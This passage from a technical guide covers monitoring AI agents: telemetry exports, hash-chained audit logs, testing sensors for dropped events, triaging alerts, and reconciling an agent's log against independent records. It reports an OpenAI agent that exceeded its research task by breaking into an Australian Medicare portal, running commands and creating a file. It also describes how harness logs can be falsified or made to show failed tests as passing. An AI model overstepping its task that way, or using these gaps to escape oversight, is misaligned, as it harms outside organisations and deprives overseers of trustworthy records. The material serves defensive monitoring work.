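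Anthropic explains that the counter for ordering events restarts whenever Claude Code does, so a resumed session can contain the same number twice, which can cause errors in a join. An investigator should sort by time first and use the counter only to break ties. If a call makes a Git commit and an optional setting is on, the event can include the commit's identifier, which an investigator can use to find the change in the repository. This is one of the few cases where the export connects a call to its lasting effect.

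The user information recorded in an event depends on how the user signed in. With a Claude account, events include an email address. With a plain API key, or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, they normally include only session and installation identifiers, so the operator has to add the person's name. In channel sessions of Claude Tag, which people use from Slack, Claude works under the organisation's shared identity, so the user fields do not reliably show who made the request.

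Most of the content is off by default:

| Content | Default export | Setting that adds it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | Length only | OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS |
| Text of the model's responses | Length only | OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES |
| Commands and other tool arguments | Size only | OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS |
| Names of MCP tools from servers the user configured | The placeholder "mcp_tool" | OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS |
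| File contents and command output | Omitted | OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT, with tracing on |
| Full requests to the model and its replies | Omitted | OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES |
| The model's extended thinking | Omitted | None |

If agent A were Claude Code with these defaults, its record of call 7 would show that a shell command ran for about two seconds, but not that the command was publish.sh. Without the script name, the operator would have only process ancestry and time to link the call to its effects. With tool details on, Claude Code exports shell commands in full, though it truncates other long arguments. Commands can contain passwords, so this setting also creates a privacy problem for whoever stores and reads the events.

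Claude Code's tracing feature is in beta and also off by default. When tracing is on and Claude Code runs a shell command, it puts the identifiers of the trace and the current tool execution into an environment variable, TRACEPARENT, which the command's child processes normally inherit. It adds the same kind of identifier to web requests to MCP servers. A script that supports tracing can attach its own records to the tool call. Even if the script doesn't support tracing, a sensor that recorded each new process's environment variables could link the process to the exact call. The sensor could then distinguish between two copies of a script running at once, unless the script deleted the variable before starting other programs.

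The operator still has to link each effect to the agent and instruction that caused it. Anthropic states that Claude Code supplies only the raw events and that the operator's own security software must handle correlation across sessions, anomaly detection and alerting.

### What Microsoft's agent monitoring exports

Microsoft addresses the problem of shared accounts by giving each managed agent its own identity in the company's directory, with an owner, a sign-in log and a risk score. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026) describes this identity as the link between Microsoft's security, directory and administration tools. If agents A and B each used such an identity to reach the file-sharing service, its log could show which of them had shared the Payroll folder. It could not show this if a developer had given both agents the same stored credential.

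Agents report their activity to Agent 365, Microsoft's service for managing them. *Agent 365 observability concepts* explains that one user message and the agent's reply form a tree of steps, such as model and tool calls, that share a trace identifier. The records go to Defender, where analysts can search them, and to Purview, Microsoft's compliance service. When a task passes through several agents or services, each has to pass the context on, and Microsoft warns that monitoring is incomplete without it. The table that analysts search in Defender also omits some fields that Microsoft marks as necessary for connecting a step to its parent or for Defender's own displays.

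These traces come from the agent's own software, so, like ADR's sessions, they are not independent evidence of effects. An operator who wants independent evidence needs the logs of the applications the agent used. Scalzi recommends turning on the Microsoft 365 connector, which brings the activity logs of Microsoft's office services into Defender. If the connector is off, Defender can still block a suspicious action by an agent built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents without much programming, but Microsoft notes that no alert about the blocked action will appear in the Defender portal.

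Copilot Studio agents send their records automatically, but the Chinese edition of Microsoft's documentation, *Copilot Studio的可观测性集成* ("Copilot Studio observability integration"), lists several exceptions. The records cover only sessions in which the user has logged in, and they leave out agents that serve more than one organisation or have names longer than 42 characters. Microsoft also removes sensitive data from users' messages and truncates long outputs, tool arguments and tool responses. An analyst who finds no record of an agent should therefore check its name and session type before concluding that it was idle.

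Microsoft's products have different defaults for prompts. Microsoft includes the input messages for agents built with the Agent 365 toolkit for Python unless the developer suppresses them. Scalzi advises administrators to switch on "prompt evidence collection" in Defender so that investigators can see excerpts of what the user and the agent wrote.

Defender can also monitor agents on employees' own machines, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It collects data through the agent's hooks, or by inspecting its network requests if it has no hooks. Scalzi found the feature only in Defender's beta channel and recommends testing it on a few devices first. Hooks run at points the harness controls, so they can capture the command that started publish.sh but not everything the script did next.

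## Checking that the telemetry is complete and unaltered

In the payroll example, the operator could suspect agent A only because its connection appeared in the records. If the operating system's log and the network monitor had both missed that connection, agent B would have had the only known connection to the file-sharing service at the time, and the operator would probably have suspended the wrong agent.

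A record's reliability depends on its integrity and completeness. A record has integrity if nobody has altered its entries since the system wrote them, and it is complete if every relevant event has an entry. Signatures and hash chains, the usual safeguards for audit logs, protect only integrity.

### What a hash chain can detect

In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Changing an old entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the hash stored in the next entry.

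*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes an audit log for agents and tests it on 10,000 events. The researchers edited and deleted events at ten positions in the log. The hash chain alone caught nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only changes to the last event, which has no successor to check it. Storing separate hashes for each batch of events caught these changes too. The system also needed a fingerprint stored outside the log to detect two conflicting versions of the log that were each internally consistent. With all these layers it caught every change, but the tests covered only events already in the log, not events that were never recorded.

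A hash chain also cannot show by itself that nobody has removed entries from the end. The first 900 entries of a valid 1,000-entry chain also form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening layer for AI agents that design genomes, therefore lets the verifier compare the log with an entry count and latest hash stored elsewhere. In the released version, one administrator controls both the log and the verifier, and could rewrite the log and recompute the chain. Publishing the latest hash to a store held by a second party would make the rewrite detectable, but the project does not run such a store.

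Even with that safeguard, an event that never entered the log has no effect on any of its hashes.

### Stating a claim that records can settle

An operator who says "every action is logged" or "a person approves every external email" has not said which records would prove it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable only if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. There are three possible verdicts:

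- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each action complied.
- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action broke the policy.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither, and the auditor names the missing record.

Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The firm narrows its claim about approval to say that every email the agent sent outside the firm with an attachment in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. The policy requires a grant, which is a permission from the firm's authorisation server that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email.

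The auditor compares three records. The first is a signed, hash-chained log that the agent writes. The second is the authorisation server's log of grants. The third comes from a mail gateway that every external email must pass through. The gateway logs deliveries and computes the attachments' hashes itself.

| Email | What the records contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | The agent's log names a grant. The server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and hash | Complied |
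| tx-23 | The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window but no grant. The gateway logged the delivery. The server's log is complete and has no matching grant | Broke the policy |
| tx-31 | The agent's log names no grant. A storage migration lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable |
| A fourth email | The gateway logged it under the agent's account. The agent's log has no entry for it, and the server has no matching grant | Undecidable |

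The violation in tx-23 is enough to disprove the claim about March, whatever happened with the other emails. The chat confirmation does not help the firm, because P-7 requires a grant from the server and the agent's own interface wrote the confirmation. But the missing grant does not show what the person who clicked "confirm" understood or intended.

Reporting tx-31 as a violation would be a mistake, because the lost log may have contained the grant. The auditor should report the loss separately as a record-keeping failure.

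The agent's log passes its signature and hash checks even though the fourth email is missing from it. The agent may have sent that email outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway could settle this in future by recording which program sent each message.

### Two histories with the same log

Zhao proves that an auditor cannot detect omitted actions from the agent's log alone. Suppose the agent sent two emails, a and b, both with valid grants. In another history, it also sent email c without a grant and left it out of the log. The log contains only a and b in both histories, with identical hashes and signatures.

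An auditor who reads only this log must give the same verdict whether or not the agent sent c. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent it, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it did not, so only "undecidable" cannot be wrong. If the gateway also recorded c as the agent's email, the auditor could tell the two cases apart, and a complete log of grants would then show the violation.

The proof rests on several assumptions:

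- The agent and the team running it write their own records. They may leave out an action, but they never record one that the agent did not take.
- Independent writers, such as the gateway, are outside that team's control and accurately record what passes through them.
- The team cannot alter or forge the independent records.
- If an independent writer logs an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave that approval.

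The agent's log alone can't support the claim, whether or not we assume that all its entries are real, because allowing invented entries would only add histories that fit the same log. That assumption matters more for contradicting a claim, because the auditor relies partly on the agent's own entry to attribute tx-23 to it. The assumption that independent records are accurate is harder to meet in practice, since sensors drop events and gateways can be misconfigured.

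Zhao uses this model to derive three conditions for supporting a claim about an agent. The coverage condition requires evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation, such as an independent record of every action. When the policy requires a person's approval, the authorisation condition requires an independent record showing that the person approved the action together with the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient. The third condition requires testing completeness separately from integrity, because checking the entries an agent submits cannot reveal the ones it left out.

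These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The gateway's log would also be incomplete if the agent could send email without going through the gateway. Zhao has not tested the method on real agents.

### A hash chain that verified 28 false logs

Zhao cites an experiment by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, as evidence that this can happen with a real harness. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and then made aider write false logs while it worked on 14 tasks. In 14 runs, aider left the model's first reply out of its log. In another 14, it added a closing statement, which the model had never written, that every test had passed. All 28 logs passed the hash-chain check, because aider computed the chain from whatever it wrote.

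The researchers also kept a log outside the harness. One program sat between the harness and the model and recorded every request and reply. Another recorded which processes started and which files changed. Searching aider's log for each reply in the outside log revealed all 14 missing replies. Searching the outside log for each statement in aider's log revealed all 14 invented statements. Neither check flagged anything in 28 unaltered aider logs.

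The 28 out of 28 result covers only two falsehoods, each repeated across 14 tasks. The researchers knew in advance what was false, and they call this their easiest test. In harder tests, they removed, changed or added one item in copies of logs from several harnesses, then checked each log on its own.

| Model and harnesses | Altered logs reported | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
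| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, two more harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The number of false alarms in the DeepSeek row depends on a list of exemptions for text that a harness may legitimately add to its log. With only the exemptions chosen in advance, the check flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs. The GPT-5.5 results are more convincing because the researchers fixed all the rules before the runs.

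Language models that read the logs without the outside record did much worse. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered logs in a set of 115 and 5% of the originals. When Dai and colleagues asked it whether aider's logs were faithful, it rejected 7 of the 14 that were missing a reply and 5 of 13 faithful ones, so it could barely tell them apart.

The outside log also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, the harness rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection. It also rejects calls with arguments it does not accept. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, SWE-agent's logs omitted 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9%), affecting 19 runs. The rejected calls never ran, so they caused no harm, but they would be relevant to a monitor checking for attempted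 misuse.

This happens unusually often in SWE-agent, but agent frameworks commonly lack an outside check. Dai and colleagues examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. They left out Claude Code because its source is not public.

The comparison mostly covers messages between the harness and the model. It did not include a search of the harness's log for every process or file change, so it does not measure how well an outside log would reveal an unlogged upload. To find effects missing from the action log, an operator needs to compare it with effect telemetry.

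### Signed records of how work was done

A signed process record applies the same protection to finished work. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose one for JFrog, a software company. A collector saves a log of each agent session that contributed to a code change. Once the change is committed, the collector signs a statement that lists the commit, the models and tools, the person responsible, and the hash of each session log. A gate blocks the code from moving on if the statement is missing or a log no longer matches its hash.

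An investigator who finds that a tool was malicious could use the records to trace every change made with it. The signature shows that an authorised signer produced the statement and that nobody has changed it since. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that the signature does not show that the statement is true or complete, and that it does not prevent deletion.

The gate would stop a commit that had no statement. But if three sessions contributed to a commit and the collector received only two, the statement would still be valid and the gate would not detect the missing session. To find it, the operator would need another record of when agents ran, such as the operating system's record of processes. The paper describes a design and reports no results from using it.

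### Testing the sensors before relying on them

An operator should start by listing every route by which the agent can affect something. The list should include the agent's tools, and also its credentials and network access, because a script can use those without calling another tool. Each route needs a record that the agent does not write, and a harmless test action that should appear in that record.

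| Route | Independent record | Harmless test |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Mail gateway's delivery log | Send a message to an outside address that the operator owns |
| Upload by a script | System calls and network traffic | Upload an empty file to the operator's own server |
| Sharing a folder | File-sharing service's activity log | Share an empty folder with a test account |
| Job that runs later | System calls made by the scheduler and its jobs | Schedule a job that writes one line to a file |
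| Tool on a provider's server | Provider's own log, if available | Call the tool with a recognisable argument |

If a route has no independent record, the operator can block it or accept that the monitor does not cover it. Blocking is often simpler. In the first set of GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues isolated the harness so that its only network connection went through the logging program, and no other outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

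The test actions should run through the agent's own account and tools. With audit rules like those of Bühler and colleagues, a test from an administrator's account might not appear even though the sensor works. But if the scheduled job does not appear, there is a real gap in coverage.

For each test, the operator should check that the entry exists and contains enough detail. *Auditable Agents* (2026) has a separate measure for each. Action coverage rate measures whether the relevant actions appear in the record, and record fidelity measures whether the entries contain the fields needed to reconstruct them. A log that lists every database call but leaves out the queries has high coverage and low fidelity. Claude Code's default export has the same weakness.

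A sensor that passes a few tests may still be unreliable. If it records all of 50 test actions, its true loss rate could be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. If it records all of 300 test actions, the upper limit falls to about 1%. Both figures assume that real actions resemble the test actions and happen under similar conditions.

Collectors also need to be tested under heavy load, when they can lose events. In *eAudit*, Sekar, Kimm and Aich ran programs that made a known number of system calls, then counted how many of the calls reached the log. When a program simulating a mail server ran at full speed, the research collectors CamFlow and ProvBPF lost about 66% and 98% of its events, respectively. Sysdig, a widely used tool, captured everything only after the researchers slowed the programs to about a third of their normal speed. Linux's auditd lost nothing but made the programs run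 five to eight times slower.

These programs did little except make system calls, and the collectors also recorded reads and writes, so most agent tasks should slow down much less. But a script the agent starts could still produce a burst of events. The researchers' own collector avoided losses at loads where the best earlier systems lost more than 90% of events.

*WOOTdroid* (2026), a paper on a tracing system for Android, points out that even one connection missing from a trace can break the link between a suspicious file and its destination.

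The operator also needs to measure how long entries take to arrive, because a late entry will look like an omission if the comparison runs too soon. For example, if the mail gateway exports its log every 15 minutes, a comparison made after five minutes can report emails as missing when their log entries are waiting for the next export.

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) uses a run only if every required sensor produced data, the counters for dropped events were at zero, and the software matched at least 95% of references to open files with a file path. These rules would also suit a working monitor, which should not count a run that fails them as clean. Even in a run that passes, up to 5% of the references could lack a file path.

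The program that compares the records also needs testing. Dai and colleagues gave theirs 199 unaltered logs, each paired with the outside record of a different task, and it reported a mismatch every time. This showed that it had not passed the genuine pairs only because its rules were too loose. It missed some of SWE-agent's unplanned omissions, flagging 15 of the 19 affected logs.

All these tests need repeating whenever the harness, tools, sensors or model change. Using the same harness code and the same 14 tasks, Dai and colleagues found misleading gaps or labels in 4 of 28 SWE-agent logs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5. The logs from the other two models had more problems partly because those models sent several tool calls at once more often, and because GPT-5.5 added an argument that the harness rejected.

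### What a reconciliation result establishes

Reconciling two records means matching their entries one by one, in both directions. Suppose an agent's log lists 500 external emails for one month and the mail gateway's log lists 503 from the agent's account. The totals suggest a difference of three, but matching the correlation identifiers gives a different picture:

| Result | Emails |
|---|---|
| In both logs, with the same recipient and attachment hash | 495 |
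| In both logs, with different attachment hashes | 1 |
| Only in the agent's log | 4 |
| Only in the gateway's log | 7 |

The email with two hashes shows that the recipient got a different file from the one the agent logged. The cause might be harmless, such as a program that converts attachments, so somebody has to look at the file. The gateway may have refused the four emails missing from its log, or the agent may have logged them without sending them.

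Suppose the gateway also records which program sent each message, and these records show that an employee sent five of the seven unlogged emails and the agent's mail tool sent the other two. This would contradict the claim that the agent's log contains every external email, because the log lacks two of the 498 emails the agent is known to have sent, or 0.4%. That percentage is a poor measure of the risk, because the two missing emails could be the only harmful ones. The percentage could also be different for file uploads and database changes, which go through different software.

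If all 503 emails had matched, the operator would know that the agent's log included every email in the gateway's log, but not whether anyone had approved the emails or whether the attachments were confidential. If the agent had also uploaded 20 files through a website, the two email logs would still match but would omit those 20 transfers. The operator therefore has to list the routes before comparing the logs.

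When a vendor claims its logs are complete and tamper-proof, a buyer can ask which record the agent does not write and which actions that record covers. Zhao thinks even good records cannot prove that a log is tamper-proof. At best, an auditor can check the log against a hash held by another party and test its completeness against an independent record.

### When to trust a sensor

**The agent cannot write to the sensor's record.** This applies to the agent's tools and scripts as well as to the model. In the first runs by Dai and colleagues, the harness inherited credentials that would have let it add entries to the outside log. None of the harnesses did so, but the researchers later gave each writer its own restricted database account. For signed process records, Kainan and Hershman keep the stored logs and the signing key out of reach of the agent's tools.

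Entries also need to leave the monitored machine quickly, because an attacker who gains control of it could destroy any that remain. Sekar and colleagues measured this exposure by stopping their test programs at random moments and counting the entries that reached the log afterwards. Existing collectors held tens or hundreds of thousands of entries in memory, in some cases about a second's worth of activity. *HARDLOG* reports that existing systems may take tens of seconds to move entries to safe storage. Its design uses a separate device and delays the most security-critical events until earlier entries are safe.

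**The operator needs to know who runs the sensor**, because whoever runs it can usually change its settings or delete its records. A company checking its own agents may trust its IT department to run it. A customer or regulator checking the company has less reason to trust that department, because it is part of the company they are investigating.

Comparing a log with a copy held by another party can help show whether the log is complete and unaltered. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the first set of GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the outside log exactly. For two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. These also matched, but the remaining 27% of calls could not be checked against a provider copy. The provider's copies contain the messages to and from the model, so they do not confirm that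 a script sent an email or changed a file.

An empty log could mean that nothing happened or that the sensor stopped working, so operators need a way to detect sensor failures. Some tracing systems overwrite old events without warning when they fall behind. *uringscope* (2026), which observes the io_uring interface that some system-call monitors miss, instead reports how many events it dropped. An operator can then see that the record is incomplete, but not which events are missing. Dropped-event counts also don't include events that the sensor was never configured to record. Operators could detect a complete sensor failure, and some configuration mistakes, by regularly running a known, harmless action and checking that it appears in the log.

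**A sensor should not depend on the record it is meant to check.** Copying the harness's log to another server protects the copy from later changes, but events missing from the log are also missing from the copy. Microsoft's agent traces and Uber's ADR have the same limitation. The mail gateway in Zhao's example is more useful because it computes each attachment's hash from the file it delivers. If the gateway recorded a hash supplied by the agent, a match would show only that the agent had given the same value twice.

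A record made outside the harness can still contain false information from inside it. Dai and colleagues tested this by making a harness report failed software tests as successful, both to the model and in the harness's log. The outside record of model traffic contained the same false result because the harness had sent it to the model. The record of processes did not depend on the harness's reports. It included the test program's exit code, which shows whether the program succeeded, and this exposed the false result in all 11 runs with false reports. The same check raised no alarms in 14 runs with accurate reports.

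## Handling alerts, false alarms and late discoveries

Someone has to deal with the alerts, and in ordinary use most of them are likely to be false alarms because harm is much rarer than in OS-Harm.

### Ten thousand ordinary runs

Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs, 100 of them misuse. The table applies the error rates that Setia and colleagues measured on OS-Harm.

| | Misuse runs caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | Total alerts | Precision |
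|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log judge | 67 | 691 | 758 | 8.9% |
| Either-channel rule | 77 | 1,727 | 1,804 | 4.3% |
| Both-channels rule | 54 | 576 | 630 | 8.6% |

The log judge's precision falls from 87% on the benchmark to 9% here, because there are now 99 harmless runs for every harmful one. If each alert takes ten minutes to review, the log judge's alerts take 126 hours and the either-channel rule's take 301. In the extra time, reviewers would find ten more misuse runs, but they would also review about 100 more false alarms for each one. The both-channels rule raises 115 fewer false alarms than the log judge but misses 13 misuse runs that the log judge catches, so its precision is no better.

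Precision depends on the share of runs that are misuse (m), recall (r) and the false-alarm rate (f):

precision = (m × r) / (m × r + (1 − m) × f)

When misuse is rare, this is close to m × r / f, so precision falls roughly in proportion to the rate of misuse.

| Share of runs that are misuse | Log judge | Either-channel rule | Both-channels rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 33% | 51% |
| 1% | 8.9% | 4.3% | 8.6% |
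| 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.9% |

If 1% of runs are misuse, the log judge's false-alarm rate would have to drop from 7% to about 0.7%, with no loss of recall, for half of its alerts to be correct.

A reviewer does not have to take the alerts in the order they arrive, because the operator knows which judge raised each one. Applied to the same 10,000 runs, the OS-Harm results divide as follows:

| Who flagged the run | Misuse | Harmless | Share that is misuse |
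|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges | 54 | 576 | 8.6% |
| Log judge only | 13 | 115 | 10% |
| State verifier only | 10 | 1,036 | 0.9% |
| Neither | 23 | 8,173 | 0.3% |

More than half of the alerts come from the state verifier alone, and only about one in 100 of those is misuse, so these figures suggest reviewing them last. The figures for alerts from the log judge alone are very uncertain because they rest on a single false alarm in the benchmark. The review order would be different in the browser environment, where the state verifier alone caught 16 harmful runs with no false alarms. Operators therefore need to recalculate this table for their own agents.

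Real error rates may be higher or lower than the test's. Of the 89 harmless OS-Harm runs, 38 contained a planted instruction, so they probably looked more suspicious than ordinary office work. A company whose staff test security systems might see more false alarms. Even without such differences, 6 false alarms in 86 runs are compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 14%, or roughly 300 to 1,400 false alarms in the example. Recall also depends on the kind of harm. On deliberate misuse alone, the state verifier caught 27 of 41 harmful runs and the log judge caught 25, although the log judge did slightly better on the whole benchmark.

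### What Snowflake's reviewers found

Snowflake, which sells software for storing and analysing data, has published figures for alerts on real work. Its detector reads the logs of agents used inside the company and looks for users who direct an agent towards a cyberattack or other unauthorised activity. Reviewers examined 610 sessions that the detector had flagged:

| Reviewers' decision | Sessions | Share |
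|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92% |

Precision was 3.4%, or 8% if all 28 unresolved sessions turned out to be real. Most of the authorised sessions involved work that resembles an attack, such as reviewing defences, checking permissions or troubleshooting. Snowflake found that neither the agent's technique nor the model's confidence could substitute for knowing the context.

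Snowflake's post is the company's account of its own log-based detector. It gives no recall, because the review covered only flagged sessions, and no false-alarm rate, because it omits how many sessions the detector examined. Snowflake says the results do not represent accuracy in production. The post also cites 98.2% accuracy for fast decision models, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many test cases were harmful. A monitor that never raised an alert would be 99% accurate in the 10,000-run example.

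A second post from Snowflake describes a version that also looks for overreach. A small model screens every log, and a stronger model reviews the flagged ones with added context, such as the person's role and the scope of any authorised testing. Snowflake tried it on about 6,000 sessions from staff who attack the company's systems to find weaknesses. The first stage found potentially risky activity by every one of these staff. After the second stage took their authorised scope into account, the system raised no alerts.

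The result shows that the second stage can remove many false alarms, but because the model also changed, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the context. A monitor that ignored this team would also have raised no alerts. A better test would include some sessions in which a tester attacks a system outside the agreed scope.

In another trial, on about 12,000 logs from engineering staff, the system flagged three people. One was a real case in which an agent had terminated a process for every user of a cloud workspace. The other two were false alarms, caused by software development that looked like network mapping. Three other models reviewed every log, including those the system had cleared, and people examined the cases where the models disagreed. This review could have produced an estimate of recall, but Snowflake does not report how many missed cases the review found.

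Snowflake now runs the system on about 18,000 logs a day and says it flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or fewer than 36. At the OS-Harm rate, a log judge would raise over 1,200 false alarms on the same number of logs. A company can evidently keep alerts few enough for a small team to review, although a detector that misses most misuse would also raise few alerts.

### Whether somebody authorised the action

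Inspecting the environment would not have shown whether most of Snowflake's 561 authorised sessions were authorised. A scan of the company's network has the same effects whether it is run by a thief or by an employee hired to do it. Access settings show what an account was able to do, not whether somebody entitled to decide had allowed the action. That decision is usually recorded in another system.

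| Effect | Record that could show permission | Detail to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Agent probes other machines | Agreement for a security test | Target addresses and dates |
| Agent shares a folder with an outsider | Approval from the folder's owner | The outsider's account and the folder |
| Agent deletes a database table | Approved change request | The table and the database |
| Agent uploads a file | Policy on destinations, or approval for that transfer | The destination and the file |

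The permission has to predate the action, and the agent must not be able to write to the record that contains it. The grants in Zhao's email example meet both conditions. An approval written after the alert may explain the action, but it does not show that anyone had permission at the time.

A claim of authorisation in the prompt cannot replace such a record, because a malicious user can write a false claim. Setia and colleagues' log judge mentioned an authorised environment in 55% of the harms it missed in the shell and browser tests and in 54% of those it caught, so the mention did not indicate whether its verdict was right. A judge that could look up the permission would not have to rely on the prompt's wording.

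Permission records can also be too broad. A salesperson may be allowed to read the whole customer list and still misuse an agent to take it to a competitor. If the record covers the person's role but not the specific transfer, the reviewer has to ask the person's manager or the data's owner. Until someone answers, the reviewer should classify the run as unresolved, like the 26 unresolved Snowflake sessions, and not as confirmed misuse.

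### An order for reviewing runs

Fixed checks come first because they cost almost nothing to run and an operator can apply them to every run. An inexpensive log judge or a statistical test can also cover every run. *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a product, still in private preview, that layers checks in this way. A lightweight pass checks all traffic for statistical anomalies, and a language model examines the unusual sessions. In Google's example, a user asks to see 100 items at a time, and an inventory agent calls its listing tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No single call breaks a rule, but the pattern of calls is unusual.

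The state verifier is too expensive to run on everything, so the operator has to choose which runs to check. It is better to select runs by what the agent could have affected, such as saved payment details, sharing permissions or a production database, than to use the verifier only to confirm the log judge's alerts. Checking only those alerts amounts to the both-channels rule and can't find a harm that the log judge missed. If 1,000 of the 10,000 runs met the selection criteria, the verifier would cost about $36 instead of $360 with DeepSeek and raise about 160 false alarms instead of 1,600.

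The operator should also inspect a random sample of the remaining runs to find harms that the selection missed. Measuring recall this way requires reviewing many runs. In the example, the either-channel rule leaves 23 misuse runs among the 8,196 it clears, so a reviewer would have to examine about 3,600 of them to find ten. Planting harmless test attacks gives an estimate sooner, but only for attacks that somebody has thought of.

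People should review the runs on which the judges disagree, starting with the combination that has most often been right for that type of agent. At Snowflake, a reviewer can confirm a detection, mark the activity as authorised or ask for more context. The reviewer must give a written reason for each decision, and later reviewers can add to the record but not overwrite it. The software treats dropped inputs and unreadable model replies as failures, not harmless runs.

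Reviewers can also dismiss correct alerts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that staff dismissed some flags on faulty training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use too long. Those flags concerned training tasks rather than agent runs, but a reviewer who has just closed 100 false alarms could easily make the same mistake with the next alert. The operator can find out how often this happens by having a second person recheck a sample of the dismissals.

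Once a reviewer confirms a case, the operator can write a fixed check that tests the thing that needs protecting rather than the agent's exact route. Running the check on old records before switching it on shows how many alerts it would have raised. Google is working on a way for its customers to do this with their own rules.

### What reviewers can see, and how long to keep it

Monitoring also creates a privacy problem. Google's product requires the customer to record the text of prompts and responses, and a state verifier may open the same mailboxes and files that the operator wants to protect. Most people whose data reviewers read will have done nothing wrong. In the example with 10,000 runs, the either-channel rule would send 1,727 harmless runs to reviewers.

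Before any model reads a session, Snowflake's software removes sensitive data and replaces identities with aliases that last only for that session. If a final scan still finds sensitive data, the software rejects the whole session. Authorised staff can still find out who was involved. Because the aliases change between sessions, the model cannot link several suspicious sessions to the same person. Another program with access to the real identities has to do that.

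Redaction can also remove the evidence. In the email to a group that included an outsider, the outsider's address was the only sign of trouble. Replacing it with an alias and the label "outside the organisation" would hide the person's identity but still show that the group included an outsider. A reviewer could then request the address, and the system could log the request and the reason.

Customers may also not want their model supplier to read their data. Snowflake helped OpenAI design Private Safety Processing, which runs automated safety reviews without OpenAI keeping the customer's content. No outside person reads the content, and the customer investigates the alerts and decides what to share. This protects ordinary customers, but it also leaves a customer who is misusing the agent in charge of investigating the alerts about that misuse.

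Deciding how long to keep records involves a similar compromise. Deleting them early limits the damage from a leak but can destroy evidence of an incident that nobody has noticed yet. In the 2026 incidents described below, the developers found harmful runs between about eight weeks and seven months after they happened, so 30 days of logs would have been too little. One option is to keep connection records and file hashes for a year, and full prompts and file contents for a few weeks unless they belong to an open case. Investigators could later use the connection records to find which runs had reached a particular site, but not what the agents did there. Laws on monitoring employees differ between countries and may require shorter periods.

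### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This was overreach, since the agent was only supposed to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages that the government released to parliament.

The agent first failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the portal, which Services Australia runs. According to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the model got the server to run commands through its public interface without logging in. It read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records.

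| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, OpenAI re-examined its records of earlier training and evaluation runs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), relaying OpenAI's account, reports that this review uncovered the June break-in. Services Australia learned of it by email.

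The test file is the clearest change an inspection of the server could have found. Services Australia might have detected it by comparing the server's files with a baseline, if the file was in a monitored folder and the agent had not deleted it. OpenAI could not do this because it did not control the server. The extent of the changes is also uncertain. In September, Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reported that investigators were still examining a claim that the agent had written files to an internal server. Most of the known activity was reading, which a comparison of files would miss.

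OpenAI had a better chance of detecting the incident early from its own logs. The agent's failed attempts at the first institution were a warning, and its tool calls probably included the commands it sent to the server. A list of the sites it contacted would not have been enough, because its task gave it a good reason to visit the portal. A fixed check for repeated refusals from a government site could have stopped the run or sent it to a reviewer. The evidence seems to have been in the log for almost eight weeks before anyone looked.

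Another four weeks passed between the discovery and the email. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The email then sat for about a day and a half in a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, said the inbox was prone to hoaxes. An operator whose agents use other organisations' systems should know in advance whom to contact there.

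### The actions Anthropic disclosed in October

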